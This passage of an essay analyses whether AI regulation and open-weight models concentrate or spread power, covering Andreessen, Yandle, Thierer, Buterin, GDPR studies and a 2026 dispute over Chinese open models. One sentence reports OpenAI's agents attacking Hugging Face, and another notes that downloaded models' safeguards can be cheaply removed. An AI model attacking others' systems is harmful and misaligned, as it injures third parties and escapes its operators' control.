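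This is a good argument about who will get to use AI, but it gives little evidence about who will control it. Almost anyone can use Google's search engine for free, and a court still ruled that Google had an illegal monopoly. Two per cent of the value of something as useful as AI could also be an enormous fortune in very few hands.

Andreessen worries more about control when he turns to speech. After sitting through years of arguments over what social media companies should remove, he concluded that any system for restricting the worst material keeps expanding, because officials and activists always want more restrictions. He expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world", so whoever decides what it may say would have far more influence than any social media moderator. He calls this expansion of restrictions inevitable, which is too strong. Meta ended its American fact-checking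 programme and relaxed its rules on speech in January 2025, so pressure can also lead companies to restrict less.

The manifesto is written mostly in sentences that begin "We believe". Its argument against central control comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who held that no planner can run an economy well because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers. Prices collect some of that knowledge, and a planner who overrides them loses it. Andreessen concludes that "Markets prevent monopolies and cartels", and he lists both among his enemies, along with central planning and regulatory capture. He also puts Verdon's online alias at the top of a list of patron saints.

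Andreessen's practical plan partly conflicts with this creed. He wants large AI companies to build as fast as they can without legal protection from competitors, start-ups to face no obstacles and get no government help, and open-source AI to face no regulatory barriers. But he also wants governments and companies to work together on defence against misuse, and to act "in concert" to make Western AI dominant over China's. A government that works this closely with its leading AI companies has a strong reason to protect them. Verdon called a mix of companies and government the worst case, and Andreessen's last proposal could lead to something like it.

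### Bootleggers and Baptists

Andreessen took his account of how cartels form from Bruce Yandle, an economist who went to work for the American government in 1976. Yandle expected companies to welcome his efforts to get rid of costly rules, but he recalled in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that some were afraid he would succeed.

His example is the laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors must close that day. The regulators are content too, because a simple rule is easy to enforce and leaves them fewer chances to make an embarrassing mistake. Andreessen moves the story to Prohibition, when the whole country banned alcohol.

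Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) argues that lasting regulation of this sort needs both groups. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to act, and the bootleggers supply money. The details matter because bootleggers want a ban on Sunday sales, not on Sunday drinking. His favourite case is the Clean Air Act of 1977, which made every new coal-fired power station install expensive scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. Environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of dirty coal in the eastern states, who would otherwise have lost customers to cleaner mines in the west.

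Applied to AI, the model predicts something like this:

1. People who sincerely fear AI persuade politicians that they must act.
2. The leading companies agree in public and help to write the details, which their lawyers understand better than anyone else in the room.
3. The regulator adopts a uniform rule, such as a licence for every new model, and lets models already on sale stay there.
4. Start-ups and volunteer projects can't afford the licence, so fewer of them compete.
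5. Anyone who tries to repeal the rule has to argue against safety, and the sincere campaigners help to defend it.

This argument doesn't require anyone to lie, and Andreessen grants that the Baptists may be right about the danger. He thinks the bootleggers win anyway, citing the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to rein in the banks after the financial crisis. The biggest banks are now much larger than they were in 2008. But several of them grew by buying failing rivals during the crisis, before the act existed, so their size is weak evidence of the act's effects.

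Yandle was less fatalistic. In 1983 he described how airlines, trucking companies and the telephone monopoly lost their legal protection once technology and costs changed. He also pointed out that people could still find an open saloon on most Sundays, even though bootleggers and Baptists both supported Sunday closing laws.

The leading AI companies have not consistently supported the regulation that is supposed to protect them from competition. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models guard against catastrophic harm. Anthropic gave it cautious support after amendments, and the governor vetoed it. By May 2025 Altman was telling senators that it would be disastrous to make companies get government approval before releasing a model. If this opposition also counts as a sign of capture, on the grounds that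 the companies were holding out for rules that suited them better, then the theory fits any position they take and predicts nothing. The details a company lobbies for are more useful evidence. A clause that exempts existing models would be suspicious, whereas a duty that falls only on the largest developers would be unlikely to benefit them.

The model also applies to people who want fewer rules. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper from George Washington University, concludes that the moral arguments that win can vary dramatically from one administration to the next. The argument that the United States must beat China has been very successful in Washington, and many people who make it are sincere. Chip makers and technology investors also profit from it.

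### A state that governs through AI

Adam Thierer argues against state control of AI in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote it in June 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the government own half of the largest AI companies and some Trump administration officials had discussed taking shares in them. Thierer opposes both outright ownership, which he calls "hard" nationalisation, and shareholdings or profit-sharing deals, which he calls "soft" nationalisation.

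He argues that officials are bad at choosing technologies. A government that owns shares in AI companies has to decide which companies and methods to support, and companies then put their effort into pleasing officials. He adds that copying a centralised system would weaken America against China, because America's technological lead came from private companies that were free to experiment and fail.

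Thierer draws his account of capture from Alfred Kahn, an economist who studied public utilities. Kahn observed that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to depend on the existing companies, because they deliver the service. It then starts to treat their interests as the public's. President Carter put Kahn in charge of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline fares and routes, and Kahn decided that the only solution was to abolish it. Government ownership would make this problem worse, because a government that owned half of OpenAI would lose money every time a start-up took one of OpenAI's customers.

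Thierer's last argument concerns speech. He thinks officials could put pressure on an AI company over its models' output, much as the Trump administration has used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. He notes that the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, a Republican, has threatened broadcasters' licences over jokes about the president and coverage of the Iran war. He also quotes the free-speech campaigner Greg Lukianoff, who warns that a government monopoly on advanced AI could "dominate and distort the production of knowledge itself".

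These examples show officials using whatever control they have, and in the steel case a small legal right gave them power over a business decision. They are much stronger evidence against shareholdings and licences that officials can withdraw than against ordinary laws, and Thierer himself prefers broad taxes and generally applicable regulation to public ownership. The large companies also seem to oppose public ownership, though they may want protection from competitors. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, calls federal shareholdings "a Trojan horse for partial nationalization".

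The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, worries more about what officials themselves would do with AI. CEI's *Misalignment by design* warns that AI could become the operating system of the administrative state, the agencies that make and enforce most rules. A benefits office using AI could make the same mistake about everyone at once, while a few hundred clerks can make only so many bad decisions in a day.

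CEI also sees subsidies and government contracts as a form of control, because an agency that pays for AI will want a say in how it works. It applies the same reasoning to data centres and power lines, which officials could use as choke points. The argument also applies to plans for the state to share out AI's profits, which would make citizens depend on the officials who hand out the money. A progressive could answer that people who lose their jobs to AI will depend on somebody anyway, and that they can at least vote officials out.

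Libertarians fear both the state and the firms it protects, and surveillance often involves both because the state buys its tools from companies. Mises Wire, a libertarian outlet, accuses Palantir, the data-analysis company that Peter Thiel co-founded, of helping federal agencies build a central database of citizens. It calls Thiel a "fake libertarian". Some investors who use libertarian language sell to the agencies that libertarians fear.

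The Michigan and Dutch benefit scandals, which progressives cite, are some of the best evidence for CEI's worry, because public agencies made the false accusations. The two camps would still disagree about the remedy. Progressives want a right of appeal and bans on some uses, while CEI wants the agencies to do less.

Thierer relies mainly on variety among AI models to check the state. If many companies offer models whose outputs reflect different views, officials will find it harder to control what people read. This is a sensible defence against censorship because readers can switch models, but it could fail if the government pressured all the providers, which federal orders to AI companies in 2026 have made easier to imagine. Variety does little to limit surveillance, because people can't choose which police force has authority over them.

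### Verdon and a right to own AI

Guillaume Verdon wants a check on power that works even if the state and the big companies cooperate. *Guillaume Verdon*, a December 2024 interview in the libertarian magazine Reason, describes his aim as making sure that AGI comes quickly and "remains beyond the control of a single corporation or government".

Effective accelerationists, as members of Verdon's movement are called, base their doctrine on physics. They believe that life and civilisation tend to organise themselves to capture and use more energy, and that competition leads to the discovery of better ways to do so. This is roughly what Verdon meant by calling AI a "conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". On this view, a central authority that decides which experiments may go ahead would interrupt the search for those better ways.

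Accelerationist doctrine doesn't quite support Verdon's opposition to concentrated power. If growth is the goal, and one giant company with the most chips turns out to grow fastest, an accelerationist has no obvious reason to object. To oppose that company, Verdon needs a separate belief, either that concentration always slows growth in the end or that liberty matters for its own sake. Many libertarians hold the second belief, but it doesn't follow from thermodynamics.

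One question in Reason's interview is whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI". The Second Amendment gives Americans the right to keep and bear arms, and many of its supporters see armed citizens as a check on tyranny. The equivalent for AI would be a right to own and run models, so that the government could never be the only one with powerful AI. A citizen could use such a model to check official claims, find holes in a new law or defend a computer against intrusion.

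Open weights are valuable because nobody can cut off a model that is already on a user's own machine. But they equalise only the quality of the model, not the computing power available to run it. If a police agency runs a million copies and a citizen runs one, the agency can read everyone's messages while the citizen is still working through a single document. Verdon's company, Extropic, is designing a new kind of chip for running AI models, and had raised about $14 million in early funding by the time of the interview. Cheap, efficient chips would help ordinary users, but the agency could buy them too.

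The right to own a model also depends on somebody making one. Training a leading model costs far more than hobbyists can raise, so they rely on companies or governments to publish weights, and those companies or governments may stop when it no longer suits them. Verdon's plan would be much stronger if groups of volunteers could train leading models themselves.

### Buterin's defensive version

Vitalik Buterin shares Verdon's fear of central control but thinks speeding up everything would make the problem worse. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposed "d/acc", where the "d" stands mainly for defensive and decentralised. The a16z crypto show's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, a debate from April 2026, presents d/acc as a more careful kind of acceleration that tries to avoid both concentrated power and loss of control. Verdon mostly dismisses the danger of losing control.

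Buterin argues that if attacking is easy and defending is hard, people who feel unsafe will accept a powerful protector, who may end up ruling them. If defending is easy, small communities can look after themselves. He therefore wants to speed up technologies that favour the defender, such as vaccines, air filters, secure software and tools for checking whether information is true. Speeding up all technology would also speed up weapons and surveillance.

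He fears companies as well as governments. In a series of Twitter polls, he asked whether people would rather delay advanced AI by ten years or let a single group monopolise it, varying the group each time. In all nine cases, most people chose the delay. His followers are not a representative sample, but the polls suggest that many technology enthusiasts dislike a corporate monopoly as much as a government one.

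Buterin (2026) later turned this into a broader theory of the balance of power, in which people have good reason to fear big business, big government and the mob. Size has always brought advantages, but large organisations used to lose some of them to others as workers left with their skills and competitors copied successful products. They lose much less when customers can use their software but never inspect or alter it. Buterin would spread some of these advantages again, partly by making it easier for outsiders to build products that connect to a dominant platform without its permission. Antimonopolists would recognise this idea, and it involves more regulation than Andreessen would like.

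Defence is hard to tell from attack, because an AI system that finds holes in software helps both the people who patch them and the people who break in. Buterin's emergency measure would also give a few institutions a veto over most of the world's AI. In January 2025 he suggested that the world might need a way to cut available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two if AI became too dangerous. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved them every week. To prevent favouritism, he made the approval all or nothing, so that nobody could switch off a rival's chips and leave their own running. Someone who thinks every central authority eventually falls into the wrong hands would probably still reject the scheme.

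### One compliance bill, two companies

The libertarian case against regulation relies heavily on fixed costs, which are the same whatever a company's size. In an invented example, a new law requires every AI company to spend $500,000 a year on outside tests, reports and legal advice. A large company has five million customers and a start-up has a thousand, and each customer pays $2,000 a year. Before the law, both companies keep 10% of their revenue as profit.

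| | Large company | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $10 billion | $2 million |
| Profit before the law | $1 billion | $200,000 |
| Compliance cost as a share of revenue | 0.005% | 25% |
| Profit after the law | $999.5 million | −$300,000 |
| Profit if the law exempts small companies | $999.5 million | $200,000 |

The large company could recover the cost by charging each customer ten cents more. The start-up would have to charge $500 more, and most of its customers would presumably leave. It would need $5 million in revenue, two and a half times what it has, to break even at the old price.

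The large company makes $200 a year from each customer, so it needs 2,500 new ones to cover what the law costs it. If three start-ups like this one close and all their customers move over, it gains 3,000 and ends up $100,000 better off. A company can therefore profit from a rule that costs it money, which is why Yandle's bootleggers support rules that other businesses oppose.

The result depends on the cost being fixed. If the law cost every company 1% of its revenue instead, the large company would pay $100 million and the start-up $20,000, and neither would gain an advantage. If the law exempted small companies, the start-up would be slightly better placed than before. The example also leaves out any benefit from the tests, such as the trust an unknown start-up might gain from customers by passing them.

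### What the studies found

The best evidence on whether regulation favours large technology companies comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 leading websites and recorded which outside vendors each used for services such as advertising and measuring visits. In the week after enforcement began, the sites used 15% fewer vendors for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, so concentration among vendors rose by 17%, and much of the gain went to Google and Facebook.

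Two details complicate what looks like strong support for Andreessen's side. The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, although it lasted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely. The study also measured which vendors websites chose, not what vendors paid to comply. A site that fears a fine may keep Google because Google seems safer than a company it barely knows. If so, exempting small vendors from paperwork would not have helped them much.

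Peukert and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed about 110,000 websites from a year before the law took effect to six months after, and found a similar pattern. Every vendor lost business, but Google lost less than the others and gained market share. Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and estimated that the law drove out about a third of them and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. This may be the most worrying result from a libertarian perspective, because market shares don't reflect apps that were never built.

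Compliance costs in general don't quite follow the pattern in the example above. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) used data on workers' occupations to estimate the share of their wage bill that American businesses spent on following government rules between 2002 and 2014. The share averaged 1.34%, rising with workplace size up to about 500 employees and then falling. The very largest workplaces therefore had an advantage over medium-sized ones, but the smallest did not carry the heaviest burden, perhaps partly because of exemptions for small businesses.

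These studies measure costs and market shares, not whether lawmakers did what an industry wanted. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about this question. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning that companies influence which problems politicians think about. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned companies' control of information.

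The experts mostly feared that capture would produce weak regulation, or none, whereas Andreessen fears too much regulation. Seventeen interviews can't show how often either outcome occurs, and people who work on AI policy may be inclined to want more regulation. Still, the study exposes a gap in Andreessen's account, because he looks for capture only in new laws and an industry can also capture a government by persuading it to do nothing.

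This research supports a modest version of the libertarian claim, that badly designed rules can quickly help large companies. None of the studies measures an AI licensing system, and in the one with the clearest rise in concentration, most of that rise faded within months.

### Can markets, investors and thresholds answer the case?

Cloud computing is a counterexample to Andreessen's claim that markets prevent monopolies. No licensing law protects Amazon and Microsoft there, yet British customers rarely switch provider. High building costs and the difficulty of moving data are enough to keep rivals small. Thierer replies that the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI companies a few years ago, which is a fair point about AI models but not about the data centres they run on.

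After Kahn deregulated the airlines, fares fell for decades and new airlines appeared, so travellers gained a great deal. Then mergers left four airlines with roughly two-thirds of domestic traffic. Removing a captured regulator was probably right, but it didn't keep the industry competitive for good. A libertarian can answer that newcomers have a chance to undo concentration in a free market, but not under a legal monopoly. That answer is more persuasive in an industry where a newcomer can start small.

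Critics also point out that investors gain from this argument. In margin notes on Andreessen's essay, the writer Alan Jacobs objects that Andreessen questions the motives of anyone paid to study AI's dangers but never his own, although he will become far richer if his vision comes true. Andreessen does say at the end of the essay that his firm backs AI companies. The firm has invested in Mistral, which publishes many of its models' weights, and in xAI, one of the large developers, so it does not represent only small companies.

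The firm replies that start-ups need someone to represent them because established companies already have lobbyists. a16z says the Baptists-and-bootleggers problem is "exactly why we built our policy and political program". In The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, the firm's head of AI policy, Matt Perault, likewise presents its proposals as a way to avoid rules that entrench large companies. These replies are reasonable up to a point, since an argument can be sound even if the person making it stands to profit. But Andreessen should apply the same standard to salaried safety researchers, and he doesn't.

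The most practical objection is that lawmakers can exempt small companies, as in the last row of the table. New York and California reserve the main duties in their frontier AI laws for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Libertarians reply that an exemption can be narrower than it looks. The GDPR, for example, excuses organisations with fewer than 250 employees from some record-keeping, but not if they regularly handle personal data, as most do. Libertarians add that large developers can pass their costs on to start-ups that use their models, and that a later legislature can lower the threshold.

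Thresholds can discourage growth too. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) studied France, where many labour rules apply once a company has 50 employees. Companies just below that size were noticeably less likely to innovate, and they estimated that the rules reduced innovation across the economy by more than 5%. An AI company approaching $500 million in revenue might also hesitate. That seems less likely, though, because a company of that size can pay for a few safety reports much more easily than a French company with 50 workers can absorb a whole set of new labour rules.

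## The 2026 dispute over restricting open-weight models

Open weights are the libertarian camp's main defence against the two powers it fears, companies and governments, because neither can take back a model that people have already copied. In July 2026 the Trump administration considered restricting the most capable open models, most of which came from China. Much of the American technology industry objected, and the administration backed down. The dispute was partly about security and trade, but it also raised the question of whether free models spread power at all.

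The federal government had already considered the question in 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked the public whether the government should restrict open models. The NTIA was acting under an order from President Biden. In July, it reported that restrictions were not yet needed, according to Fortune (2024). The best-known open models at that time came from Meta.

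### How Chinese models caught on

Several leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch easily between models, Chinese open models rose from 1.2% of usage in late 2024 to nearly 30% during 2025, according to ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage*. The industry measures usage in tokens, which are chunks of text about as long as a word.

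American companies liked these models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and almost as good as the best American ones. Airbnb runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built one of its models on a version of Kimi, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI.

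Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less than comparable models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, one of Anthropic's models. Distillation means training one model on another model's answers, which takes much less computing power than training from scratch.

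### Plans for a ban

Four days after K3 appeared, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that some officials wanted to ban such models. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese developers on its Entity List, a trade blacklist that would effectively have cut off American access without a licence. The White House had also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked these plans, but some of them had since left.

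The options in July included sanctions, the blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals on national security grounds, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises reporting by The New York Times. One unnamed source told Axios that the leading AI companies or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open models.

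David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed developers "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". His claim applied Andreessen's 2023 warning to a specific proposal. In Yandle's terms, the security officials would be the Baptists, and OpenAI and Anthropic would be the bootleggers.

### The letter of 24 July

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz, Mozilla and Hugging Face. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter in his first post on X. Google and OpenAI signed that weekend. Microsoft, which also posted the letter (2026), counted more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Amazon and SpaceX.

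On power, the signatories first argue that a business that builds on a closed model depends on one supplier. If it can download the model instead, it keeps control of its data, can adapt the model to its work and can move to another cloud company when prices rise. They say that many organisations can also sell services based on the same downloadable model, which increases competition in chips, cloud computing and applications. The signatories write that relying on a few closed models "leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers". They add that each of those models is a single point of failure, and that outsiders may be unable to detect when one goes wrong.

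They admit that nobody can withdraw a released model and that modified copies are hard to trace. They answer that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability.

Events in 2026 gave both sides some evidence. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, leading closed models refused to analyse the attack logs because of security concerns, so Hugging Face used open models that it could run itself, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. But a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China describes an attacker who breached several large South Korean financial institutions that autumn and reportedly used an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The first case shows that access to open models can help defenders, but not that defenders gain more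 from it than attackers do.

The letter asks the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to compute, invest in shared datasets and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. It defends distillation as a normal technique but accepts targeted laws against unlawful copying. It doesn't mention China or commit any signatory to publishing a model.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). On 27 July, Dario Amodei published a response on the Anthropic website. "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," he wrote, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. The next day, he and more than 1,300 other AI company employees signed a separate letter about pacing AI development.

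Amodei most fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or to repress its own people. That danger doesn't depend on whether the weights are open. The most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. He also worries that criminals or terrorists will use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and he thinks open models are riskier in this respect because their developers can't monitor users or withdraw the weights. But a ban on American businesses using Chinese models wouldn't help, since the people he fears are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

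This is a strong argument against the proposed ban, especially because it comes from a company that the ban would have protected. Blacklisting a company does not keep its weights off the internet. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, was already on the Entity List when it released what a federal standards agency called the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date.

Amodei instead proposed that the United States keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, crack down on industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, at least for some uses, but disagreed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. For example, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing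 a vaccine takes years.

The third measure would probably affect open models more than closed ones, even if the law treated them identically. If a closed model fails a test because it gives useful advice on making a virus, its developer can add a filter, monitor users and try again. The developer of an open model can train it to refuse such requests, but the House Homeland Security Committee says someone who downloads Zhipu's model can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A strict test could therefore keep the most capable open models off the market without an explicit ban.

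Whether that would be a fault depends on how dangerous the models are. If a model could help an amateur start a pandemic, stopping its release would be the purpose of the test. If the test were vague, or if officials could delay approval indefinitely, they would have the power over publication that libertarians fear. Amodei allows that training methods might make open models safer. He also concedes that testing would work only if China took part.

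### What Washington decided

After the outcry, the administration turned to making American models more competitive. In early August it completed a voluntary framework under which companies can submit closed models for government review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework explicitly places no restrictions on open models once developers have released them. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

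Pressure on Chinese models continued in milder forms. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). By November the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites any use of Chinese AI. AsiaOne described this as a "name and shame" approach and reported that officials had still not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company. A federal website had used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

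On 20 November the two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation. They compared Chinese models with equipment from Huawei, which small American phone companies bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees recommended building an American alternative, finding out where companies use Chinese models and penalising illicit distillation. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a software trade group, was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

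The open models remained legal, but informal pressure can also discourage their use. A company that hopes to win federal contracts may drop a Chinese model after a hint from an official, and no court will review that hint. Libertarians have good reason to watch for such pressure as well as for a formal ban.

### The progressive objection to openness

In February 2026, five months before the letter, Meredith Whittaker argued that open models don't do what their supporters promise. Whittaker co-founded the AI Now Institute and is now president of the encrypted messaging service Signal. In *Open Source* (Whittaker, 2026), she says that the phrase had a precise meaning in software, where licences let people reuse and modify code, and that this arguably did decentralise power. In her view, companies since 2023 have used the good reputation of open software to promote something quite different.

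Whittaker grants that open models are useful. An organisation can inspect one, adapt it and run it without sending confidential data to a cloud company. Signal blurs faces in photographs with a small open model that runs entirely on the user's phone. But large language models need far more data, labour and machinery than a small model like this. Publishing their weights doesn't change who owns the infrastructure, who has the established routes to customers or who sets the technical standards.

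She had made much of this argument in an earlier paper with David Gray Widder and Sarah Myers West, *Why "Open" AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters* (2024). They examined what openness changes in each part of an AI system, including models, data, labour, software frameworks and computing power. They found benefits in transparency, reuse and the ability to build on existing models, but concluded that openness alone leaves the concentration of power in place. They also argued that openness can help large companies, because outside developers who build on a company's free tools improve them without pay and learn to work in ways that suit its other products.

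The list of signatories supports Whittaker's argument. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own much of the world's AI compute, and they would probably be less willing to defend open weights if open weights threatened that position.

The contract-checking start-up in the earlier payment example shows why they have little to fear. The start-up pays OpenAI $40, and OpenAI passes $28 of that to Microsoft, $20 for computing and $8 as a share of revenue. If the start-up switches to an open model that needs the same computing power, it pays Microsoft $25, including the $5 it already paid for hosting, and keeps $75 instead of $55. OpenAI loses the $12 it used to keep. Microsoft loses only its $8 share of OpenAI's revenue, and the chip supplier loses nothing.

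However, Whittaker's argument does not refute the benefits to the start-up, which is $20 better off and no longer depends on a company that could raise its prices or launch a rival product. Open weights reduce the power of model developers, which is most of what the letter promises. They barely reduce the power of the companies that own the machines, and the letter offers few ideas for doing so beyond more competition.

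### What a downloader gains and still lacks

A hospital that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers can retrain the model on its own work and keep the same version for as long as it likes. Patients' records stay in the building, and the hospital can keep using the model even if it is taken off the market. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the administration effectively forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market over security concerns. A hospital that relied on either model would have had to find a replacement.

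The hospital still needs machines that can run the model. Even at half a byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, more than forty times the 32 gigabytes on a high-end graphics card. Smaller models are easier to run but less capable. On a widely used index, the best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the leader, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

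Most organisations will therefore rent computers to run an open model. The company that owns those computers handles the data, so the hospital loses some privacy. But it can still choose its host, because many companies can offer the same open model, while only the developer and its partners can offer a closed one. This choice may be the most valuable thing open weights give ordinary customers.

People who download a model also can't see how the developer made it. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. The initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* warns that without the data and code, the original developer's decisions become everyone else's defaults. A hospital could test a Chinese model for years and still miss a flaw that appears only in unusual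 circumstances. The same is true of a closed American model, which outsiders can examine even less.

Running a model takes skill as well. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79% used open models but only 51% had put one into a working product, compared with 63% for closed models. Mozilla blames a lack of tools and support more than model quality.

### How far behind open models are

The research group Epoch AI estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average. Mozilla estimates 4.4 months, based on how long a task each model can complete. As of September 2026, the best open model was only three points behind the leader on the index and cost 60% as much to use.

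The gap is wider for some kinds of work. When experts compared the two models' results on professional tasks, Anthropic's Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 points on the Elo scale, which is also used to rank chess players. With that lead, Fable would win about 63% of direct comparisons. This is a clear advantage, but many businesses would accept a slightly weaker model if it cost much less.

Open models are a good check on a company that overcharges, because a customer such as a law firm that wants to check contracts loses little by waiting four months for one. They are a poor check on an organisation that needs only a short lead. A government that wants to break into foreign computers, for example, might use those four months to find thousands of flaws that nobody else knows about.

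The figures also compare only released models, so they understate the lead of a company that keeps its best model to itself. If American officials are right about distillation, Chinese developers stay close partly by training on American models' answers. A closed developer that stopped selling access to its best model would deprive them of that model's answers, and the gap might grow.

The short delay also creates a security risk. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. If open models catch up fast enough to weaken a monopoly, dangerous abilities will also reach criminals within months. Both camps tend to overlook this connection, the libertarians because they trust defenders to keep up and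 the progressives because they often doubt the danger.

### What an open-model token earns

Open models account for 20% of tokens but only 4% of revenue, according to the most often quoted figures, which the Open Source Initiative attributes to Mozilla. If 100 tokens brought in $100, the 20 open-model tokens would bring in $0.20 each and the 80 closed-model tokens $1.20 each. Open models therefore earn one sixth as much per token as closed models.

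The arithmetic is right, but the figures seem to be older than they look. Mozilla's July 2026 announcement gives open models "roughly a third" of usage and the same 4% of revenue, which would make the ratio about one twelfth. The 20% and 4% closely match the results of *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025), an economic study of OpenRouter that covered May to September 2025, according to Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*. Mozilla may have combined a newer usage estimate with an older revenue estimate, which would make the one-twelfth ratio unreliable.

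More recent data come from Vercel, which routes requests from business software to many models. In June 2026, open models handled 29% of its tokens but accounted for under 4% of its customers' spending, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026).

| Source and period | Open share of tokens | Open share of money | What an open token earns compared with a closed one |
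|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue, May–September 2025 | 20% | 4% | about one sixth |
| Mozilla, July 2026 | about 33% | 4% | about one twelfth |
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | under 4% | less than about one tenth |

Use of open models has since grown quickly. They handled a record 62% of Vercel's tokens on 22 August, up from 11% in April, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). Their share of spending more than doubled in July to 8.6%. On OpenRouter, eight of the ten most used models in August had open weights, and Chinese developers built seven of those eight.

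These platforms attract customers who like to switch, so their figures overstate the change. OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market when Nagle and Yue studied it, and neither platform counts chatbot subscriptions or models that people run on their own machines. In July, only 6.1% of American businesses that spend money on AI paid for a platform that serves open models, up from 4.5% in January, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026).

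Anyone can host an open model, so hosts compete until the price per token is not much higher than the cost of computing. The low price is good for customers but bad for the model's developers, who have to pay for training. Open models earn a small share of revenue, and part of it goes to hosting companies that trained nothing. Closed developers collect most of the money that could pay for the next generation of models, so they could keep a monopoly over research funding long after closed models had lost their monopoly over use.

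The shares are weaker evidence of whether customers can leave a supplier, which matters more for power. Nagle and Yue found that many OpenRouter customers stayed with closed models even when an open one was cheaper and did better on standard tests. They estimated that switching would have saved customers across the market $24.8 billion in 2025. The cost of changing software, trust in familiar brands and unease about foreign models could all explain why customers stayed. The surge on Vercel suggests that at least some customers can overcome these obstacles within months.

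### Who stood to gain

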